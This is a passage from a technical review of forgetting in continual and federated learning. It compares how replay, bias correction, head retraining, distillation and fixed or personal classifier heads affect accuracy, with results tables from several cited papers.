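The earlier three-class example shows how weight alignment and a score shift can give different results. After two steps with all rows training, the old A-example scores 1.16 for A and 1.69 for C. Weight alignment multiplies row C by 0.74, which lowers its score to 1.25, still above A's. Subtracting 0.6 from C's score instead lowers it to 1.09, so the network classifies the old example correctly. It also still classifies the new example correctly, with scores of 2.22 for C and 0.59 for A. The error arises because row A has turned away from the old example, which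 the score shift can make up for in this example but weight alignment can't.

Lesort and colleagues found that removing the biases b_k from a linear head before training didn't help. This is consistent with the success of bias-correction methods, because the rows can still favour recent classes without the b_k. Bias correction acts on the final scores, so it can also offset a preference that comes from the rows. The "bias" it corrects is a tendency of the whole classifier rather than the trained numbers b_k.

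Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler correction in *What Must Replay Preserve?* to find out which errors such methods can repair. After the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, they added a single number b to the scores of all that task's classes. They chose b so that the average probability of the newest task matched its share of the classes (10%). This shift can't change the ranking of classes within the newest task or among the older ones, so it can only correct confusion between the two groups.

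Deng and colleagues' main network used DER++, which stores the network's scores along with each image and trains the network to reproduce them later. The stored scores cover all 100 classes, including those it hasn't learned yet. When the researchers stopped training the network to match the scores of classes learned after an image entered the memory, final accuracy fell from 37.6% to 22.5%. When they instead replaced all these stored scores with −2, accuracy stayed close to 37.6%. This kind of replay therefore seems to protect the head mainly by keeping the scores of newer classes low on old images.

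Next, they trained new networks and compared several differences in accuracy before and after the shift:

| Comparison | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of not matching the scores of later classes | 14.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Cost of swapping stored scores among classes already known | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Lead of ER-ACE, another replay method, over plain replay | 12.8 | 0.3 |

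A single-number shift repaired most of the damage in the first row but hardly helped in the second, where swapping the scores had taught the network wrong relations between classes of the same task. The shift also removed nearly all of ER-ACE's advantage. DER and DER++ still led plain replay by 4.8 and 5.7 points after the shift, so they do more than correct the preference for new classes.

Deng and colleagues chose b for the first two comparisons using 500 images held out from the training set. The replay memory held only 500 images, so this correction would double the storage. It also assumes knowledge of how common the newest classes are at test time. They present it as a diagnostic rather than a finished method.

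### When the stored images are too familiar

Fitting the correction on the replay buffer would save that storage, but when Larue fitted a separate bias for each task this way in the simplex-head network described earlier, test accuracy fell by 11.8 points. That network had put nearly all stored images in the right task, but fewer than half of the test images.

The most likely reason is that the stored images no longer showed the errors that needed correcting, whereas Deng and colleagues' withheld images did. The two experiments also used different heads and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

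Larue's own correction estimates how the old classes have moved and spread:

1. Run the available training images through the previous body and the current one, and fit a linear map from the old features to the new.
2. Use the map to move the stored average of each old class to its estimated new position.
3. Estimate each class's spread from the stored images, and limit the differences between classes so that none can claim too large a region.
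4. Move each average part of the way back towards its corner of the simplex, further for classes with a wide spread.
5. Score each class by its distance from the image's features, divided by its spread, and combine this with the original score.

With q classes per task, the distance score has a weight of q/(q + 1). On Split CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, that is 91%, so the method comes close to replacing the head with a nearest-mean classifier. These results all use the same features and 200 stored images:

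| Classifier | Accuracy | Right task |
|---|---|---|
| Original simplex head | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| With a task bias fitted on stored images | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| Larue's method with the same spread for every class | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Larue's method without the original score | 46.2% | 48.4% |
| Larue's full method | 49.7% | 51.4% |

The full method gained between 1.5 and 8.0 points over the original head on three datasets with two buffer sizes each. This suggests that one can correct a buffer's statistics without storing more images. But the method needs a copy of the previous body to fit the map, and it still assigned almost half of the CIFAR-100 test images to the wrong task.

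Retraining on stored images can also work well. To choose which parameters to retrain, Zhao and colleagues gave each group g of layers a sensitivity score

S_g = G × C_g / Σ_h C_h

where C_g is the group's average change between tasks and G is the number of groups. A score above 1 means that the group changed more than average. In ResNet-18, the groups above 1 were the head and batch normalisation, which together contain about 0.15% of the parameters. After ordinary training ended, 300 steps on the stored images updated these parameters alone. The table gives accuracies on five-task CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images:

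| Training method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A-GEM, which uses stored images only to adjust the direction of updates | 19.3% | 55.3% |
| Plain replay | 45.7% | 57.7% |
| iCaRL | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| DER++ | 59.1% | 61.7% |

The A-GEM network had almost completely failed on old tasks, yet changing a tiny part of it nearly tripled its accuracy. The stored images alone can't explain this gain, since a network trained from scratch on them reached only 30.4%. Much of the difference must have come from the A-GEM network's features.

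Retraining helped A-GEM most, and A-GEM never trained directly on the stored images. This fits the idea that stored images are most useful for repair when the network hasn't yet memorized them. But A-GEM also had the most accuracy to recover, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. Their networks trained for only five epochs per task, so even the replay networks may have fitted their buffers less closely than Larue's did.

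Another version drops replay during training and periodically retrains part of the network on stored images. Using roughly half the computation, it reached 58.0% on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain replay with one round of retraining at the end. It had to retrain about a quarter of the parameters, including some convolutional layers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested this version with the head left out of the retraining. Accuracy was much lower on a sequence of medical images with new classes in each task, but little different on PACS, where the classes stay the same and only the style of the images changes. The head therefore seems to need repair mainly when new classes arrive, as one would expect from its update rule.

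### Protecting the head without stored examples

Privacy rules or limited storage can prevent researchers from keeping any old images. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues compared methods that need no old images. They trained a ResNet-18 with a single head on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and combined weight penalties with prediction distillation, the technique behind Learning without Forgetting.

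Their networks also replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Training on new classes can then leave the old ones out of the loss, so it doesn't push down their scores.

| Protection, with separate outputs | Final accuracy | Forgetting when the task is named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 63.4 points |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 7.7% | 58.5 |
| Prediction distillation | 25.2% | 27.2 |
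| Prediction distillation and elastic weight consolidation | 22.7% | 7.8 |
| Prediction distillation and an equal penalty on all weights | 21.6% | 15.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | 56.2% | |

Smith and colleagues conclude that weight penalties best protect the body, while prediction distillation with separate outputs best protects the head. The lower rows of the table fit this conclusion well. Adding a weight penalty to distillation greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model was told the task at test time, and kept the features closer to their earlier state. When elastic weight consolidation and distillation were combined, switching from separate outputs back to a softmax lowered final accuracy from 22.7% to 7.3%.

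With elastic weight consolidation alone (second row), the network lost 58.5 points even with the task named, almost as much as with no protection. If the method had protected the body and failed only because the head was biased towards new tasks, naming the task should have revealed much less forgetting. The weight penalty therefore protected the body only when combined with distillation, so the two methods depend on each other more than the division into body and head implies.

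The penalties reduced forgetting but lowered final accuracy because they also made new tasks harder to learn. Pretraining on ImageNet reversed this ranking. Distillation alone reached 26.6%, while adding elastic weight consolidation raised this to 31.1% and adding an equal penalty on all weights raised it to 35.6%. Smith and colleagues argue that pretrained features need to change less for new tasks, so restricting the changes interferes less with learning them.

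In a further comparison without pretraining, simple replay of 2,000 stored images (20 per class) reached a final accuracy of 24.0%. Distillation, which trains the network to imitate its own earlier outputs, reached 24.6% without any stored images. Both were more than 30 points below the accuracy from training on all the tasks together.

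## How does training across different clients cause forgetting?

Most of the experiments so far trained one network on data that arrived in stages. A network can also forget when all the data exist from the start but are split among clients that can't share them. In that case, the training procedure partly determines which layers are affected. Some procedures average the clients' weights, and others train one set of weights on each client in turn. Split learning averages the lower layers and trains the upper layers on each client in turn.

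### Three training procedures

Federated averaging, the standard parallel method, repeats these steps in every round:

1. A server sends the current weights θ to the clients.
2. Each client k trains its own copy on its own data and returns the result, θ_k.
3. The server replaces θ with the average Σ_k (n_k/n) θ_k, where n_k is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total.

Sequential federated learning has no averaging step:

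1. The server chooses an order of clients for the round.
2. The first client trains the model on its data and passes it to the second, which does the same, and so on.
3. The last client's model starts the next round.

Split federated learning divides the network at a cut layer. In the common version known as SplitFedv2, a round goes as follows:

1. Each client runs a batch of images through its own copy of the lower layers and sends the activations and labels to the server.
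2. The server holds a single copy of the upper layers and takes the clients one at a time. For each client it computes the loss, updates the upper layers and sends back the error signal.
3. Each client uses that signal to update its lower layers.
4. Once the clients have gone through all their data, an aggregator averages their lower layers.

In federated averaging, forgetting comes from client drift. Each client's copy of the model moves towards that client's data, and the average of the copies may suit none of the clients. In sequential training, updates from the latest client overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Split federated learning has both problems, with drift in the lower layers and overwriting in the upper ones.

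A model with a single weight w can show both effects. Suppose client A's loss is 4.5(w − 1)² and client B's is 0.5(w + 1)², and each client trains until its own loss is zero.

| Procedure | Final w | Loss for A | Loss for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on both | 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| Averaging the two local results | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A first, then B | −1 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
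| B first, then A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging does badly because it ignores how much more steeply client A's loss rises. If each client took only one small step before averaging, the result would be an ordinary step on the combined loss, so the drift comes from the extra local steps. Sequential training can do better or worse than averaging, depending on which client comes last.

Forgetting also depends on how the server weights clients when it averages their models. In *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise five mental states from brain recordings held by five clients. One client had about 85% of the data, including all the examples of two of the states. When the server weighted clients by their amount of data, the large client dominated the average, and accuracy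 fell from 47–49% after the first round to 40% after the eighth. With equal weights, overall accuracy rose over 15 rounds, but accuracy fell towards zero on the two states that only the large client had.

### Clients that return every round

Federated clients usually return, unlike the old data in a strict task sequence, so the network repeatedly forgets and relearns the same things, and its final accuracy depends on where in the cycle training stops. Clients' data also often overlap. If 80% of each client's images show one class and the rest are spread over nine others, every class's row in the output head still gets some updates from every client that raise that class's score.

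Training on the same clients again doesn't guarantee that the model will recover from forgetting. In the one-weight example, another round doesn't fix this because no value of w suits both clients. A large network may have weights that suit all its clients, and repeated rounds can then bring it closer to those weights.

### Accuracy depends on the place in the queue

In *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients, each with 80% of its images from a different class. They used the split procedure to train MobileNet, a compact image network, from scratch. The clients ran the first four of its 26 layers. The server went through the clients in the same order in every round. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 43%, compared with 80% when every client had the same mix of classes. The network was most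 accurate on the classes that dominated the last clients' data.

To measure this imbalance, they defined a performance gap. If A_l is the accuracy on class l and there are L classes, the gap is

PG = (1/L) Σ_l max_k |min(0, A_l − A_k)|

The gap is the average distance between each class's accuracy and the highest class accuracy, which equals the highest accuracy minus the average. With accuracies of 80%, 50% and 20%, the distances are 0, 30 and 60 points, so the gap is 30 points. CIFAR-10's test set has equally many images of every class, so the overall accuracy equals the average class accuracy, and adding the gap to it gives the accuracy on the best class.

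They also measured backward transfer, here as a positive number: each class's highest accuracy at the end of any earlier round minus its final accuracy, averaged over classes. The table gives medians over at least ten runs of MobileNet, with 80% of each client's images from one class. (The 43% above comes from a single run.)

| Order on the server | Clients per class | Accuracy | Performance gap | Drop from peak |
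|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 45.0% | 29.0 points | 33.5 points |
| Fixed | 5 | 43.7% | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Fixed | 10 | 41.1% | 43.4 | 28.0 |
| Random in each round | | 35.0% | 46.4 | 56.0 |

With several clients per class, the fixed order puts all the clients with the same main class next to each other. In the procedure Tirana and colleagues describe, the server processes one batch from every client before returning to the first. With one client per class, a batch of mostly cats is followed by one of mostly dogs, and so on, but with ten clients per class, the server processes ten batches of mostly cats in a row. Accuracy on the best class rises from about 74% to 85%, while average accuracy falls. In a snapshot taken within an early round, the network mainly predicts the class that dominated the latest group of clients.

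The drop from peak can miss this kind of forgetting because it compares accuracy only at the ends of rounds. In a fixed order, a class that comes early may be learned and forgotten again in every round, so its accuracy is never high when it is tested. For example, with ten clients per class, ResNet-101, a much deeper network, had a drop from peak of only 21 points, the lowest of its four results, but its accuracy was 21.3% and its performance gap was 69.7 points. The best class was therefore at about 91%, and the other nine averaged less than 14%.

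When the client order is random, a different class comes last each round. Accuracy on a single class could be near 100% after one round and far lower after the next, which explains the large drop from peak. A fixed order is steadier but favours the same classes every round. Tirana and colleagues tried reversing the order on every other pass through the clients. When 60% of each client's images came from one class, this narrowed the gap by up to 12% but didn't improve accuracy. When 80% came from one class and there were ten clients per class, it made little difference.

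These effects were weaker on other data. When MobileNet learned CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories with one client per category, accuracy was 36%, compared with 44% for evenly mixed data, and the gap was only three points wider. The random order was slightly more accurate, at 38%. So the order of clients matters most in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which have few classes, each dominating a large share of the training.

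### Moving the cut

If sequential training of the upper layers causes the imbalance, giving the clients more layers should reduce it. Tirana and colleagues moved MobileNet's cut from layer 4 to layers 15 and 23, using 100 clients, ten per class. They report that accuracy rose and the performance gap narrowed as the cut moved up, and they conclude that overwriting on the server does more harm than drift among the clients.

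The evidence for this trend is mixed. The paper reports that the gaps at the lowest and highest cuts were very close, and its appendix lists MobileNet with 80% dominant classes as an exception. ResNet-101 fits the trend better. As the clients took over more layers, its classes became more equal in accuracy, and it came closer to its result on evenly mixed data.

With 80% dominant classes, federated averaging, which averages the whole network, gave 54% accuracy, against 43% for split training. Its performance gap was also much smaller than that of split training with any cut. With the highest cut, the clients in split training train layers 1 to 23 in parallel and the aggregator averages them, just as in federated averaging. The procedures differ only in the last three layers, which the server trains on one client after another. Training just these layers in sequence is therefore enough to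 make accuracy much more uneven.

This result concerns the upper layers as a group, not the head alone. The last three layers include the head, and even the highest cut leaves the head on the server with layers below it. The error signal for the clients' layers passes through the upper layers, so overwriting those layers can also alter the features. Tirana and colleagues didn't train a linear probe or return the head to earlier weights, either of which could have separated these effects. Their method, Hydra, trains several copies of the last layers and averages them.

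Combining averaged lower layers with sequentially trained upper layers may itself cause some of the damage. In another comparison, SplitNN, the original sequential form of split learning, reached 53%, close to the 55% for federated averaging, although its performance gap was 44 points against 15.7. Split federated learning in random order, which combines the two procedures, reached only 35%. One possible reason is that the server trains the upper layers on activations from each client's own lower layers, and the aggregator then replaces those lower layers with an average that the upper layers were never trained on. Retraining the upper layers after the averaging would test this, but none of these experiments did so.

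### Passing one model from client to client

Sequential training of the whole network can do better than averaging even though it causes forgetting. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this forgetting in *SFedKD*, using CIFAR-10 images split unevenly across ten clients. They trained the model on every client in random order for ten rounds, giving 100 training stages in total. Accuracy on individual classes swung widely from one stage to the next. The model was most accurate on a client's data just after training there, and lost much of that accuracy after training on the next client. Forgetting grew as the clients' data became more different.

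They then compared final accuracies in a larger test, with 100 clients of which ten took part in each of 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, each client had images from only two classes:

| Data | Federated averaging | Plain sequential training | SFedKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very unequal amounts per client | 32.5% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10, more equal amounts | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes per client | 33.1% | 33.0% | 40.2% |
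| HAM10000 (images of skin lesions) | 48.2% | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Plain sequential training was far ahead of averaging on three of the four datasets, and level with it on CIFAR-100. The comparison favours sequential training in one respect, because the model gets about ten times as many successive updates for the same amount of client work. In a round of averaging, ten clients each train for five epochs in parallel, so the model advances by five epochs' worth of updates. In a sequential round, the same clients train one after another, so the model advances by fifty. The extra updates may make up for what the model forgets.

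This doesn't contradict the results of Tirana and colleagues, who found that averaging performed better than a procedure that trains only the upper layers in sequence. The networks, the numbers of rounds and the ways of dividing the data also differed.

SFedKD reduces overwriting with distillation. At the start of a round, the server picks five of the previous round's ten models as teachers, choosing them so that their clients' data together cover the classes as evenly as possible. Each client then trains on its own labels and also to match the teachers' outputs. This matching has two parts, and the teachers have different weights in each:

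- For the probability of the correct class, teachers whose clients had similar data count more, because they know the classes that the current client is learning.
- For the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, teachers whose clients had different data count more, because they know classes that the current client lacks.

In a separate test on the first CIFAR-10 setting, plain sequential training reached 50.6% accuracy. Distillation with equal weights for all teachers raised this to 60.4%, and the two sets of weights raised it to 64.3%. Most of the gain came from distillation, as in the task sequences where Learning without Forgetting helped. *SFedKD* reports accuracy for its method but no forgetting score, so part of the gain could come from better learning rather than less forgetting. It also has no test that separates the head from the body.

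### Replacing layers in a Mars rover's network

The layer replacement experiment in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* is the most direct attempt to locate forgetting in a federated network. It simulated 30 rovers that jointly trained a network to label every pixel of Mars photographs by terrain type. The mix of terrain differed greatly between rovers. They learned five types first and further types later, while replaying a few stored images. A server averaged their weights after each round.

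The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each terrain type, this divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area they cover together, and it then averages over the types. The network scored 45.0% on the first five types before it learned any others. The experimenters then put one group of layers from the later network into this early one, and tested it again:

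| Layers taken from the later network | mIoU on the first task | Change | Reported share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation head | 21.4% | −23.6 points | 87.1% |
| Upper backbone layers | 46.5% | +1.5 | −6.9% |
| Lower backbone layers | 43.6% | −1.4 | 6.5% |

According to the paper, each share is the change divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three changes. That sum is 26.5 points, so the head's share should be 89.1% and the others −5.7% and 5.3%. The reported shares differ from these by more than rounding can explain, but the differences hardly affect the conclusion.

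A bigger problem is that the total adds up results from three artificial combinations of old and new layers, rather than measuring how much the network forgot. The paper doesn't compare this total with the later network's own loss on the first task, and the two can be very different. If later training in the earlier two-layer example had changed the weights from 1 and 1 to u = 2 and v = 0.5, the output would be the same, so the network would have forgotten nothing. But putting the new v into the old network would halve the output, so the replacement test would still show a large loss in the head.

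The theory that accompanies the experiment doesn't solve this. In it, total forgetting is approximately a weighted average of the losses from the single replacements. But for small changes in the model's parameters, the total should be close to the sum of those losses. If two groups of layers each raise the loss by 1, the total rises by about 2, whereas the weighted average is 1.

The backbone results are better evidence than the 87.1%. With the old head, the later network's upper backbone layers performed slightly better than the old ones, and its lower layers did almost as well as the old ones. So neither group had drifted far enough on its own to cause much damage. The paper doesn't report the decisive test, which would be to put the old head on the complete later backbone. If the score returned to about 45%, the head would be responsible for nearly all the forgetting.

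Even then, the result might not apply to networks trained from scratch. The backbone started from ImageNet weights, and replay was active throughout, both of which tend to protect features. The new head also has outputs for terrain types that the old network never learned, so some of the 23.6 points may come from the head labeling pixels of old types as new types, rather than from changes to the rows for old types.

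The paper's method corrects the updates of each group of layers separately, most strongly in the head. On the same dataset, it reached 30.4% over all terrain types. The score fell to 21.2% without the head's correction, to 28.2% without the upper backbone's, and to 30.0% without the lower backbone's. This also suggests that the head needs the most protection, but the comparison is unequal because the head's correction used a larger module and extra information about each class. Without the head's correction, the method also scored lower than ordinary replay with the same strength for all layers, which reached 26.8%.

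The experiment also does not show that differences between the rovers caused the damage to the head, because it did not include a matching replacement test on pooled data. When the same method trained on the pooled data of all 30 rovers, its final score was 32.6%, only 2.2 points higher. In this case, learning the terrain types in stages probably did more harm than spreading the images over many rovers.

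### When tasks and clients both differ

The rovers are an example of federated class-incremental learning, in which new classes arrive over time and clients also differ at any one moment. *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2025) studies a harder form in which clients may have no tasks in common. The clients' output heads may then cover different classes, so a server can't simply average them row by row.

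They treat both kinds of difference as conflicts between gradients. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means a small gradient descent step on one task raises the loss on the other. Their method looks for updates that avoid conflicts between old and new tasks on each client, and between clients on the server.

With ten clients and two CIFAR-100 classes per task, federated averaging reached 31.7% accuracy, with average forgetting of 25.2 points. The new method raised accuracy to 52.8% but reduced forgetting only to 24.3 points, so most of the improvement must have come from learning the tasks better. With 20 classes per task, average forgetting under federated averaging was only 5.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how little information a two-class task contains about the whole dataset. But smaller tasks also make the sequence longer and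 the choice within each task easier, which leaves more accuracy to lose.

A lower forgetting score can hide a lack of progress, as in Gül and colleagues' class-incremental test on brain recordings. The five clients learned two mental states, then two more, then drowsiness, for which only one client had data. Federated averaging ended at 20% accuracy, the same as always guessing the newest state, with average forgetting of 43.4 points. Their best method added replay and two penalties, one on changes to important weights and one on each client's distance from the shared model. It cut forgetting to 14.4 points, but accuracy was still only 19.4%.

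Gül and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from each state's highest accuracy to its final accuracy, so adding average forgetting to average final accuracy gives the average peak. This peak was 63.4% with federated averaging and 33.8% with their best method. They point out that the network trained with their best method still recognised two or more states at the end, so what it retained was less one-sided. But the reduction in average forgetting came entirely from lower peaks, not from higher final accuracy.

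## Do fixed, personal or multiple heads help across clients?

Clients with different data pull a shared network in different directions, and the head is the layer closest to their labels. Researchers have tried keeping the clients' heads identical, giving each client its own, and repairing or merging heads afterwards. The table lists the main designs, the methods that use them and what the experiments measured.

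| Design | Methods | What trains on each client's data | What the server does | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed head for everyone | FedBABU, SphereFed, FedETF | The body | Averages the bodies | Accuracy. FedBABU's tests also cover classes that a client lacks |
| A personal head for each client | FedPer, FedRep | The body and the client's own head | Averages the bodies | Accuracy on each client's own data |
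| A head retrained at the end | CCVR | The whole network | Averages everything, then retrains the head | Accuracy of the shared model |
| Several heads merged every round | Hydra | The body and one of the heads | Averages the heads into one | Accuracy, gaps between classes, and drops from each class's peak |

### A random head that never trains

Oh, Kim and Yun (2021), in *FedBABU*, made one change to federated averaging. Every client gets the same random head W₀, which stays fixed throughout training. Client k trains only its body φ_k, and the server averages the results:

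φ_k ← φ_k − η ∇L_k(φ_k, W₀), repeated locally, then φ ← Σ_k (n_k/n) φ_k

If the heads were trainable, client A's cat row might turn towards (1, 0) and client B's towards (0, 1). Each body would then learn to produce cat features for its own head, and an average of the two bodies might suit neither head. With a fixed cat row, training pushes both bodies' cat features in the same direction.

Oh and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among 100 clients and limited how many classes each could have. They also varied the number of local epochs between averaging steps. The total number of epochs was always 320, so more local epochs meant fewer rounds. These are the accuracies of the shared model, a MobileNet, when all clients took part in every round:

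| Classes per client | Local epochs per round | Federated averaging | FedBABU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 | 1 | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| At most 10 | 10 | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Most of the 100 | 1 | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Most of the 100 | 10 | 29.6% | 26.7% |

The fixed head helped most when each client had few classes. When clients had most of the classes and trained for ten epochs at a time, it lowered accuracy by about three points. It helped much more with ResNet-50, raising accuracy from 28.2% to 51.2% when each client had at most ten classes and trained for one epoch at a time, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round.

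The rows of the fixed head must point in clearly different directions. Random rows usually do, because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. When Oh and colleagues used rows that were not at right angles, FedBABU's accuracy in one setting fell from 35.1% to 9.4%.

They also tried slowing the head down instead of freezing it, and tested the features with a nearest-mean classifier on each client's own classes. With at most ten classes per client, accuracy was 50.3% at the head's normal learning rate, 53.0% at a tenth of that rate, 54.0% at a hundredth and 54.9% with the head frozen. More than half of the gain came from slowing the head tenfold, although they conclude that freezing it completely is critical.

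### Orthogonal and equiangular heads

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SphereFed*, replaced the random head with rows of length 1 at exact right angles. They also scaled every feature vector to length 1 and replaced cross-entropy with a squared error:

L = (1/K) Σ_i (w_i · z/‖z‖ − t_i)²

where t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. To see what each change contributed, they added them separately to federated averaging on CIFAR-100 with ten clients:

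| Change | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.78% | 66.42% |
| Fixed random head | 69.35% | 67.05% |
| Fixed orthogonal head | 69.65% | 67.21% |
| Features scaled to length 1 | 69.76% | Training diverged |
| Fixed orthogonal head and scaled features | 70.87% | 71.85% |

Most of SphereFed's three-point gain came from combining its changes. Fixing the head alone added less than one point, about as much as scaling the features.

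Dong and colleagues tested SphereFed on four networks, each with a different federated training method. Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 1.7 to 3.4 points even when the clients' data were evenly mixed. The gains were only 0.3 to 2.0 points larger on the most unequal split, so much of the benefit has little to do with differences between clients.

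The same comparisons retested FedBABU's fixed random head. Its effect ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.3, far smaller than in Oh and colleagues' most favourable results. One likely reason is that the heads diverge less with ten clients that each have more data and no strict limit on their classes.

FedETF, from Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *No Fear of Classifier Biases*, uses the fixed simplex head described earlier, with a trainable projection layer below it. Its loss on client k is

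L = −log [ n_{k,y}^γ exp(β w_y · z) / Σ_c n_{k,c}^γ exp(β w_c · z) ]

where z is the feature vector scaled to length 1, n_{k,c} is the number of examples of class c on client k, β is a trained scale and γ sets the strength of the correction for unequal class sizes. If a client has no examples of a class, n_{k,c} is zero and the class drops out of the sum (for any γ above zero). The loss therefore leaves absent classes out of the competition, as in the detector experiment by Wagner and colleagues. FedETF's rows are fixed anyway, so this changes only the error signal that reaches the body.

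Li and colleagues split the data among 20 clients using a parameter α; a smaller α makes the split more unequal. On CIFAR-10, FedETF raised the shared model's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.6% at α = 0.1 and from 44.5% to 56.1% at α = 0.05. On CIFAR-100 it gained only about 1.5 points. FedRoD, which uses a similar balanced loss with a trained head, reached 55.7% and 49.9% in the same two CIFAR-10 settings, so the balanced loss may explain a good part of FedETF's gain. The remaining lead of four to six points could come from the fixed head, or from FedETF's projection layer and trained scale, which FedRoD also lacks.

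### A fixed head still leaves drift in the body

FedBABU's results show that the body still drifts. With at most ten classes per client, increasing local epochs from one to ten cut accuracy from 45.3% to 22.2%. Federated averaging lost about the same proportion, falling from 37.3% to 17.9%. Total training was the same, so the loss came from averaging less often, and in FedBABU only the body could diverge between averages. Differences in the clients' classes can't explain all of the loss, because accuracy also fell steeply when clients had most of the classes.

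Oh and colleagues measured forgetting more directly by testing each client's model on all 100 classes during local training. Accuracy rose on the classes the client had and dropped sharply on those it lacked, even with a fixed head. Since the class rows in a fixed head cannot change, this forgetting must come from changes in the body.

FedBABU was still more accurate than federated averaging on the absent classes after local training. Oh and colleagues take this to mean that freezing the head reduces the drop in accuracy. But FedBABU's shared model also tended to be more accurate before local training, so its higher accuracy afterward doesn't by itself show that the drop was smaller.

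Some evidence suggests that a fixed head reduces drift without removing it. Li and colleagues found that weights and average class features stayed more similar across clients with FedETF than with federated averaging. But federated averaging reached only 29.7% accuracy in that experiment, compared with an average of 44.5% in their main results for the same α, so the difference in drift may have been unusually large. In another test, FedETF's accuracy stayed at about 62% with one to four local epochs and fell to 54% with eight, though the eight-epoch results varied by about 11 points between runs.

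### A personal head for each client

FedPer, from Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, lets the heads diverge on purpose. Each client trains the body and its own head together, but sends only the body to the server:

(φ_k, W_k) ← (φ_k, W_k) − η ∇L_k(φ_k, W_k), then φ ← Σ_k (n_k/n) φ_k

Each client k keeps its own head, W_k, and never shares it, much as a multi-head model gives each task its own head. The personal part can also include some of the layers just below the head.

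In FedRep, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, split the local training into two stages. A client first trains its head for many steps on the current shared body, then holds the head fixed while it trains the body:

W_k ← W_k − η ∇_W L_k(φ, W_k), then φ_k ← φ_k − η ∇_φ L_k(φ_k, W_k)

The server averages only the bodies, as in FedPer. Collins and colleagues proved that, in a linear model where all clients share the same underlying features, this procedure finds those features if the clients' true heads differ enough and training starts close enough to the solution. Differences between clients help here because each client's head reveals a different part of the shared features.

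Personal heads are necessary when clients give the same input different labels. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained on photographs that 30 people had rated from 1 to 5 for their appearance. One shared model can't predict both a 2 and a 5 for the same photograph, and federated averaging with MobileNet did little better than guessing. FedPer did better because each person had their own head, which could learn that person's taste.

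In CIFAR-10 tests of FedPer, ten clients had four, eight or ten classes each. FedPer's advantage over federated averaging was largest with four classes per client and shrank as the clients' data became more alike. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey, calls it surprising that FedPer did better on unequal data than on evenly mixed data, although a client with four classes has an easier problem than one with ten.

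Results for FedRep show how misleading this measure can be as evidence of memory. Collins and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 clients and tested each client's model on that client's own classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2 classes each | CIFAR-10, 5 classes each | CIFAR-100, 20 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 89.8% | 70.7% | 41.3% |
| Federated averaging, one model for all | 42.7% | 51.8% | 32.0% |
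| Federated averaging, then each client fine-tunes the head | 87.7% | 73.7% | 55.4% |
| FedPer | 87.1% | 73.8% | 55.7% |
| FedRep | 87.7% | 75.7% | 56.1% |

When each client had two classes, training alone worked best. Those clients reached nearly 90% accuracy on their own classes without ever seeing the other eight, so that accuracy doesn't require remembering other classes. Sharing the body added about 15 points of accuracy when each client had 20 classes. But using personal heads during training was hardly better than fine-tuning a head after ordinary federated averaging.

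Li and colleagues tested both abilities in the same experiment. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1:

| Method | One shared model, all ten classes | Clients' own models, own data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 52.8% | 83.9% |
| FedRoD | 55.7% | 86.2% |
| FedRep | 26.9% | 87.8% |
| FedETF | 59.6% | 87.9% |

FedRep was among the best on the clients' own data and by far the worst as a shared model. The poor shared result doesn't mean that its body had forgotten most classes, because FedRep never trains a shared head, and any head assembled for this test would consist of parts that had not been trained together. A linear probe on the shared body would be a fairer test of its features. Collins and colleagues ran a similar test, training bodies on handwritten letters and then fitting new heads to handwritten digits. FedRep's body gave better results than those of the other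 methods they compared, which suggests its features were useful beyond the clients' own classes.

Fine-tuning a shared model for one client can cause severe forgetting. Oh and colleagues measured this with at most ten classes per client. Five epochs of fine-tuning raised FedBABU's accuracy on a client's own classes from 22.3% to 64.7%, but lowered its accuracy on the other classes from 22.5% to zero. Federated averaging's accuracy on the other classes fell from 19.7% to 3.0%. A client that might meet new classes would therefore need to keep a copy of the shared model.

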